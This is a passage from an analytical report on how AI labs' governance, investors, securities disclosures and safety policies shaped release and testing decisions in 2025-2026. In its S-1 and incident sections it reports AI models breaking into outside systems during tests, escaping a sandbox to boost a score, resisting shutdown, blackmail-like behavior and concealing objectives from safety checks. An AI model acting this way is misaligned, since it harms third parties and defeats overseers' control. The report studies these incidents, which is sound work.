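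Even then, the model might not be released. Delaware law leaves the running of a company to its board, so a resolution like this one is normally only a request. To force a release, shareholders would have to replace directors. They vote on only three seats, all of which the founders can decide, while the trust's four directors would stay.

The result can be different if the founders want the release. If the three directors elected by the general vote, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei, vote to release the model and the trust's four directors vote to wait, the model is delayed by four votes to three. But in early October one of the trust's seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. A vote then would have been three to three, and under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie and released the model. If Mowshowitz has read the rules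 correctly, the founders could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

Executives make the day-to-day decisions on releases, so someone would first have to bring the question to the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes a board committee on safety and risk. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both, so the testers' worries could at least reach directors who don't answer to the founders.

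Outvoted shareholders can still sell their shares, and the lab still has to pay for compute. The structure therefore prevents shareholders from replacing a founder who wants to wait, but it doesn't reduce the cost of waiting.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Later in May 2024, xAI announced raising $6 billion. The timing suggests that fundraising was the reason for the change, but there is no public evidence that an investor asked for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more as benefit corporations, so large investors don't generally insist that companies give up that status.

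SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. xAI's investors became shareholders in a company that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, which makes their wealth depend less on when AGI arrives. The listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nobody outside the company has a role like that of Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation, so how cautiously xAI operates depends largely on Musk's judgment.

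Alphabet's profits pay for Google DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more legal independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. When Google went public in 2004, it put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus, but that promise wasn't legally binding (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

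Outside investors can't attach conditions about AGI or restructuring to DeepMind's funding, but DeepMind also has no trust or foundation that can overrule its parent. If legal safeguards are what make labs careful, DeepMind should be less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it doesn't depend on outside investors as they do. That difference is shrinking. Axios reported in June that Google itself was planning to raise $80 billion for AI.

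### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In September 2026, three months after OpenAI filed for an IPO, Altman ruled out a listing that year. He cited AI's safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Amodei had just called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Altman and Musk had backed him. A company that expects to hold back products has a sensible reason to stay private, since public shareholders would see the missing sales within a quarter.

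OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In June it was still spending more than it earned, and listing would have required it to publish its accounts just as investors were studying Anthropic's. It would also have been selling shares to many of the same funds that had just bought into SpaceX and were about to be offered shares in Anthropic. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but a chief executive with only these commercial reasons could have given the same explanation. Amodei, who had made the call to slow down, took Anthropic public two months later.

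Whether private ownership leaves more room for caution depends on how soon a lab needs more money. A private lab has no daily share price, and a few patient investors might accept a slow year that would frighten public shareholders. But private investors can negotiate terms. SoftBank could withhold $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its structure, while no buyer in Anthropic's IPO had that power. Anthropic's private investors also had their own director, which its public shareholders lack.

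A lab that has $40 billion in cash and loses $20 billion a year must raise money again within two years, and investors can set terms each time. A lab with enough cash for ten years can ignore investors for much longer, whether or not its shares are publicly traded. By that measure, Anthropic probably has more freedom after its IPO than OpenAI has as a private company. However, this depends on the founders' voting power. If Anthropic had listed with ordinary shares, a fund that disliked its caution could have campaigned to replace three directors.

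### What Delaware law allows

Any Delaware board can delay a product if it believes the delay is good for the company in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions, and a board could easily argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more than losing three months of sales. Public benefit status matters more when waiting would make shareholders poorer even in the long run.

Benefit corporation status also matters when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a benefit corporation could also have weighed the public interest.

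Directors who choose speed face few legal limits. A benefit corporation's board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. An informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest meets this standard unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that had read a model's test results could lawfully hold the model back for a year, and it could probably also lawfully release it the next day. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit starts to cost the company money.

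Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and safety. In a privately held benefit corporation, they need 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of about 11,000. A shareholder could sue over neglect of either safety or profit. Someone harmed by the model who owned no shares couldn't bring such a case, but could still sue for the injury.

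OpenAI has an additional check because its Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if it neglects its mission. They have already used that position once to persuade OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control. No public official oversees Anthropic's trust in the same way. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the trustees might need to resist these same parties.

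### Whether any structure has stopped a release

There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's safety committee or a benefit corporation's board blocking the release of a model. They may still have an effect, because executives who expect a refusal may test for longer before they ask, and a committee that won a month's delay in private might never announce it. Anthropic's trust also gained the right to elect most of the company's board less than a year ago.

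The closest thing to a test of whether a board can delay a release is still the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman, though that wasn't about a particular release. The nonprofit board had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now, since it controlled the company outright and owed investors nothing. It lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, so changing the charter wouldn't have helped much. A board that wants to delay a release needs employees who would stay through the delay, and keeping them is harder when the delay threatens a high share price.

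A board also can't stop a release it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in 2024 that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT before its launch and learned of it from Twitter.

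## What labs tell investors about the dangers of their products

Before an IPO, American securities law requires a company to describe anything that could seriously reduce the value of its shares. Anthropic did this in the S-1 it published in October 2026, which contained far more pages of warnings than the one SpaceX published in June.

### Why companies warn their own buyers

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the S-1 left out a material fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For something that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its size, so a small chance of a huge loss can be material.

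Suppose a company knows that its model has a dangerous fault, doesn't mention it and sells shares at $83. The fault comes to light and the shares fall to $53. Buyers can claim $30 a share unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. On the 1.127 billion shares that the public bought from Anthropic, that would come to about $34 billion. If the S-1 had described the fault clearly, the buyers would have no claim. A warning therefore moves the risk of loss from the company to its shareholders without committing the company to fix anything.

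The law also affects how companies word their warnings. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, as a federal appeals court held in cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Precise predictions are also risky because investors may sue if they turn out wrong. A 1995 law protects companies from many such lawsuits, but it excludes IPOs. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise companies to disclose past incidents in detail and to keep dates and probabilities out of warnings about the future.

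These rules fit ordinary business dangers better than human extinction. The State of AI, a website about the industry, points out that the rules assume the worst outcome is a financial loss. Nobody could sue after an extinction, but a company faces legal danger earlier if investors begin to take the threat more seriously, sell their shares and ask why the company kept quiet.

Investors who care only about returns also have a reason to ignore warnings about extinction. Extinction would make every asset worthless, so an investor who sees a 10% chance of it gains nothing by selling Anthropic and buying a soft drink maker. A cyberattack by one of Anthropic's models would hurt Anthropic's shares but probably not the soft drink maker's, so these investors should give more weight to the risk of a cyberattack.

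### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the regulator. It published the document on 26 October, less than four weeks before its shares began trading. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in the document that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. The danger is greatest if people misuse AI, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. AI systems could also cause large-scale harm without human involvement if they are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

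Anthropic is itself exposed to that danger because Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warned that a misaligned model could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. For example, if Anthropic asked Claude to write the tests for its successor and Claude had a hidden fault, it might write tests that miss the same fault in the new model. Staff who trusted the tests would then release the faulty model.

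Anthropic also told investors that it may become worse at measuring how well aligned its models are, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. This could weaken a lab's incentive to test. In the earlier example of a $100 billion lab, a month of testing cost the owners $1 billion and saved them $2 billion by cutting the risk of disaster by two percentage points. If models hid their faults well enough that the month cut the risk by only 0.8 points, it would save $800 million, less than it cost, and the lab would have a reason to test less even as its models became harder to trust.

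Insurance may not cover the damage either. Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the compulsory insurance Trout proposes could cover only part of the harm.

Some of the disclosures concern past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had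 behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Investors can learn more from these incidents than from warnings about the future, because they can ask what the company did next.

Anthropic's shareholders also have a stake in how careful other labs are. The company said a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

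### When caution is the risk

Anthropic listed the consequences of one of its safety positions among the risks to shareholders. It had refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

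Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could harm its reputation however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The lab lost business over a safety position, but the pressure came from the government, not from investors. Shareholders might still come to prefer a company that avoids such disputes.

Other parts of the S-1 show how far Anthropic is willing to go for safety on its own. Mowshowitz describes AI that builds better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, which the company is counting on to keep up with its rivals. But letting Claude do more of the research could also let a misaligned model damage that research, and Anthropic warned that progress might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." The plan could therefore lead Anthropic to lose control of its models.

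In September, Amodei proposed measures to slow the industry. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but adopt the other measures only if every lab does, as Gan's model would predict. Shareholders therefore shouldn't read the warnings as a plan to stop when the danger rises. Anthropic's documents show who can pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

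### How long the warnings are

The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO document is about 69,800 words long, or almost five hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Mills compared its length with that of the same section in other technology companies' IPO documents, and Ortutay counted pages for Anthropic and SpaceX.

| Company | Main business | Words of risk factors | Pages of risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
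| Anthropic, 2026 | AI models | 69,800 | 93 of 335 |
| Quantinuum | Quantum computers | 50,400 | – |
| SpaceX, 2026 | Rockets, satellites and AI | – | 38 of more than 250 |
| Meta, which listed as Facebook in 2012 | Social network | 15,600 | – |

The length of a company's risk-factor section is poor evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its product is. Quantinuum's section is almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, though few people expect quantum computers to threaten humanity. Companies gain little by leaving out a risk and can lose a lawsuit over it, so lawyers tend to add warnings and seldom remove them. In 2020, the SEC began requiring a short summary when the section exceeds 15 pages.

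The comparison with SpaceX is more useful because SpaceX owns xAI and sold its shares under the same law four months before Anthropic's S-1 appeared. Elon Musk has publicly put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. Yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, which implies that SpaceX didn't. The law therefore seems to leave companies considerable choice in how they describe the same danger, though some of the difference may be because AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business.

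### Honesty, legal caution or salesmanship

Mills calls the S-1 "unusually candid," and its account of the four intrusions supports that. But Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by leaving them out, or by warning only that intrusions could happen.

Statements by Anthropic's staff had also made it hard for the company to leave extinction out of its risk factors. 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 9 September and said that some people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Amodei, the chief executive, estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and anyone suing Anthropic could have quoted him if the company had said nothing about the subject. That week Semafor's *How do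 you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor in which the company said it couldn't guarantee that its products wouldn't bring down civilization. The risk factor that Anthropic published six weeks later was less blunt but made much the same point.

Some critics call such warnings advertising. 字母榜 argues that talk of doom can be an extreme way to promote technology, because a company that says its product could end the world is also claiming that it is extremely powerful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs, and in June Amodei responded to Huang and others who accuse him of "doom marketing", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Ortutay also notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is.

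Amodei's remarks to investors count against this explanation. At Anthropic's investor day on 14 October, he still talked about safety but didn't bring up extinction, according to 字母榜. If Anthropic thought the danger helped sell its shares, this was the obvious place to mention it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as a mostly ordinary problem, and understates how much the company would give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei's public warnings were more specific than the S-1. In September he said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of directing a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

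The lack of legal protection for forecasts in an IPO could explain much of that gap, since a dated prediction that fails might bring a lawsuit. It doesn't explain why a company would understate what it would give up for safety, because a lab ready to sacrifice profits would have a legal reason to warn shareholders. So either Anthropic is less willing to sacrifice profits than its public statements suggest, or it took a small legal risk to reassure investors. Legal caution probably explains why the warnings exist and are so long, and the wish to sell shares may explain some of their mildness.

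Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the S-1 covers harm only where it might cost Anthropic money. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has worked with the charity Oxfam to compile a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, such as people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and doctors in Poland whose skills declined as they came to rely on AI. The S-1 mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions loss of skills. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else.

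This omission follows from the purpose of the law, which is to protect people who buy the shares, not others an incident might harm. Anthropic did say that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation." Being open about harm to others is therefore a risk to shareholders, and a company run only for them might prefer to publish less.

### Investors who wanted a pause and investors who wanted less alarm

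On 14 October, twelve days before Anthropic published its S-1, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Amodei. He asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds that held $330 billion at the end of August and serve more than 750,000 people. Most of his evidence came from Anthropic. According to 字母榜, he cited Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the risk factors in a draft S-1. Levine argued that if Anthropic wanted the industry to develop AI cautiously, it should be as cautious about going public.

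He also gave a financial reason, which was that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026). The city's funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, or about 0.002% of their assets, held indirectly through private equity. But many pension funds track a stock index, and they have to buy a company's shares once the index includes it. If Anthropic made up 1% of an index and a fund kept $100 billion in it, the fund would own $1 billion of Anthropic whatever its managers thought of AI. Such a fund also owns shares in banks, hospitals and power companies, and would lose money if an AI disaster harmed them, so it has more reason than most of Anthropic's shareholders to want more testing.

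Levine repeated his warning on 2 November and added that the offering weakened shareholders' rights, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). In a joint letter published in May by NYC Comptroller (2026), he, New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund had objected to SpaceX's reported governance plans, including founder control. His concern about Anthropic was therefore partly a pension fund's usual demand for voting rights. Shareholders with more votes could press for safety, but they could also demand faster releases.

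SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the IPO and on 10 November urged prospective investors to be cautious. Neither campaign delayed the IPO, and the shares sold above the planned price range. Investors who wanted more caution were too few, or had too little money in the company, to hinder the sale.

In August, Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, argued on the podcast All-In and on X that Amodei's warnings were feeding hostility to AI in the United States, especially to data centers. Сизов (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, quotes him in Ukrainian translation. Baker wrote that Amodei had lost the argument over regulation and would soon run one of the most important companies in the world, and said respectfully that he should try to be a more positive advocate for his industry.

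Amodei replied that his writing was about equally balanced between risks and benefits. He agreed that the public's dislike of AI was a big problem but denied that warnings were its main cause. He said ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry and suspect them of looking for new ways to cheat the public. Neither man seems to have offered data to settle the matter. If Baker is right, warnings could slow the construction of data centers that labs need. Anthropic lists opposition to data centers as a risk to its business.

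Senator Bernie Moreno made the same criticism three weeks before the S-1 appeared, accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and calling his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

Levine wanted Anthropic to postpone a sale of shares, and Baker wanted its chief executive to sound more hopeful. Neither request was about how long to test a particular model, but pressure like Baker's could still reduce what the public learns. Securities law limits how much a company can soften the risks described in its S-1, but a chief executive can stop discussing those risks in interviews and speeches.

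### What the public receives

People who don't invest in a lab depend mostly on other documents. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and any dangerous behavior it found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In its report on the model Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its previous models. This is consistent with the S-1, because the risk report assessed Anthropic's existing models, while the S-1 warned about years of future ones. After critics objected that one sentence sounded too confident about solving alignment problems, Anthropic edited the sentence to cover only the failures it had already identified.

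Unlike risk factors, system cards and risk reports can also include a rule about what the company will do if a test goes badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a lab should act when a model crosses one of the lab's thresholds, even if the lab thinks the case shouldn't count. He expects labs to find excuses when they are hurrying to release a model. Share buyers can sue over a misleading S-1, but nobody outside the company can normally sue to enforce a threshold the company set for itself.

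California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, gives these publications some legal force. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

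Late in 2026 labs began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, the day after Levine's letter, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, nearly the same access as employees. Amodei had proposed such access a month earlier, so the letter is unlikely to have caused it. METR's staff can use Anthropic's internal tools to examine its models and safeguards, and they can publish what they find. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in banks, though Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

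OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that the evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if an evaluator finds a problem shortly before a release.

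| What the public can read | Who decides what goes in | What follows if it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 risk factors | The company and its lawyers, after questions from the regulator | Buyers can sue for their losses, up to the offer price |
| System cards and risk reports | The lab | California can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Embedded evaluators' reports | The evaluator, apart from the lab's redactions | The evaluator loses credibility |

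Embedded evaluators are the only ones in this list who can both look inside the lab and publish without its approval, but they also need someone to pay for their work. They lack the legal powers of bank examiners, and a lab could let the arrangement end if it no longer wanted them.

Going public has given Anthropic a stronger reason to ask evaluators to redact their reports. An evaluator's finding could now cut its share price by 5% within minutes, which would cost shareholders about $65 billion at the first day's closing price.

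## Whether investor pressure shows in the timing of releases

Investors who sell a lab's shares after a bad test result may also sell them when a new model is late. We would expect labs that fear this to release models faster and test them for less time, especially when they need money. Some of this happened in 2025 and early 2026. But later in 2026 labs held back models and delayed training, sometimes in the same weeks they were raising record sums.

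### Shorter gaps between models

Anthropic's own announcements give the dates of its main releases in 2025.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous main model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |

The gap between Anthropic's releases more than halved in a year in which its valuation tripled. Anthropic may still have tested each model for just as long, because a lab can test several models at once. If it starts testing a new model every four weeks and tests each one for eight weeks, it can release a model every four weeks. The releases also differed in size. Opus 4.1 was a modest update to a model from May, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation.

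Anthropic announced two funding rounds in 2025 soon after releasing models, but the timing may be a coincidence. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet while Amodei was closing a funding round, and announced the round a week later. It announced its next round on 2 September, 28 days after releasing Opus 4.1. Anthropic released models so often that about 44% of the days between February and November 2025 fell within 30 days after a release, so two funding dates chosen at random would both fall in those periods about one time in five. Anthropic may also have timed its funding rounds to follow its releases, since a lab can sell its shares for more just after it has released a good model.

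Release dates match rivals' releases at least as well as they match investor pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after Opus 4.1, and Google released Gemini 3 six days before Opus 4.5. No lab can train such a model in six days, so a rival's release can affect only the launch date of a model that is nearly ready. At that stage, the lab is also deciding whether to test for another week.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

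The most direct evidence of haste concerns testing time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to that report, OpenAI had recently given the people who assess its models' risks only days to do so, and testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said that OpenAI should have become more cautious, not less.

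The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training, and that work included much more than testing, while the few days in 2025 were the time that particular testers had. Still, METR's experience fits the report, since it received GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did.

OpenAI didn't respond to the report with its own figures. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about it, the company pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, the policy on what it must do before it releases a dangerous model. A former employee told Obsolete that staff couldn't easily find out what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises. If that is right, even insiders would struggle to say how testing times had changed.

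A lab can also test less often so that its tests are more thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more comprehensive ones. Counting evaluations alone would make the lab look less careful after this change.

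### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework days after the *Financial Times* report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

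Those conditions are demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A lab whose lead is at stake has a reason to judge that a rival has already made the world more dangerous and that one more risky model would add little to that danger.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose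 its ability to do safety research.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
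| All rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case that theirs are safe | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| One rival adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic leads by three months but needs five months to make the case that its model is safe. Anthropic's policy requires it to wait only while it has a significant lead, so after about three months it could go ahead without making that case. The lead is unlikely to be much longer, because US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart," as Amodei wrote in an essay (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If several labs are level and one is careless, no promise to delay applies. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider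 pausing in other situations too.

The two firm promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

That threshold may be close. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in early November METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy counts progress across all abilities and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

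Anthropic attributed the February change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that pausing alone made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026). Neither explanation mentions investors, but a company would be unlikely to admit that it had weakened a safety promise to please them.

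### Models and training that labs held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first of several disclosures that built support for a slowdown. Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos instead of selling it to everyone. The next month it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times the February figure.

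Anthropic raised money while holding back a finished model, which is strong evidence against investor pressure. But the restriction probably didn't cause its higher valuation, because its revenue grew almost as fast as the valuation did. Investors also learned from the announcement how good its technology was. And Anthropic could keep using the model in its own research, so restricting sales didn't necessarily slow its progress towards AGI. The episode shows that investors will tolerate caution from a lab whose sales are growing very fast, but not how they would treat one whose sales are flat.

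OpenAI also paused some work after a safety incident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, but in September Axios reported that the pause covered only parts of the company's frontier-model development. OpenAI still made a major release, GPT-6 Astra, early that month, about six weeks after it revealed the incident.

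Anthropic's clearest delay came after its IPO. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

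So Anthropic slowed down alone, which its policy doesn't require when rivals are close. But delaying a model at the start costs less than delaying it at the end. A lab that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training and loses sales immediately. A lab that starts training six weeks late can use the chips elsewhere and may make up some of the lost time later.

### How close each decision was to a funding deal

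Labs were raising money, or preparing to, around nearly all of these decisions.

| Decision or report | Date | Nearest funding event | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of shorter tests at OpenAI | April 2025 | SoftBank agreed that month to arrange up to $40 billion | Less careful |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic had announced a $30 billion round 12 days earlier | Less careful |
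| Anthropic restricts Mythos | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic raised $65 billion the next month | More careful |
| OpenAI pauses some training | July 2026 | OpenAI had filed for an IPO the month before | More careful |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | November 2026 | Anthropic's IPO took place the same month | More careful |

If being close to a deal made labs careless, the last three decisions should have gone the other way. The two less careful decisions don't fit a funding deadline well either. The largest condition on SoftBank's money was OpenAI's restructuring, which didn't depend on a model's release date. Anthropic rewrote its policy after investors had agreed on a price, although the investors may have known the change was coming. In February, Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government over military uses of its models, so money wasn't the only pressure on the company.

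All the careful decisions in the table came later than the less careful ones. Anthropic's revenue had grown greatly by then, so a higher franchise value may explain the change. But models had also become more dangerous, and a lab without a model like Mythos in 2025 might have had no reason to restrict its releases.

### The terms of the calls to slow down

Labs and their employees made several public calls for slower development in 2026. Most of them asked everybody to slow down together.

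| Date | Who made the call | What they wanted | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A coordinated pause that others could verify | Labs around the world |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development if it becomes necessary | The US government, with other countries |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators in every lab and common limits on the speed of progress | Each lab for the evaluators, labs and governments for the limits |
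| 30 November | Dario Amodei | A law requiring a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Lawmakers |

The July letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, all from companies that build advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording and endorsed it, but its statement places the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and a company can sign such a statement without changing any release date.

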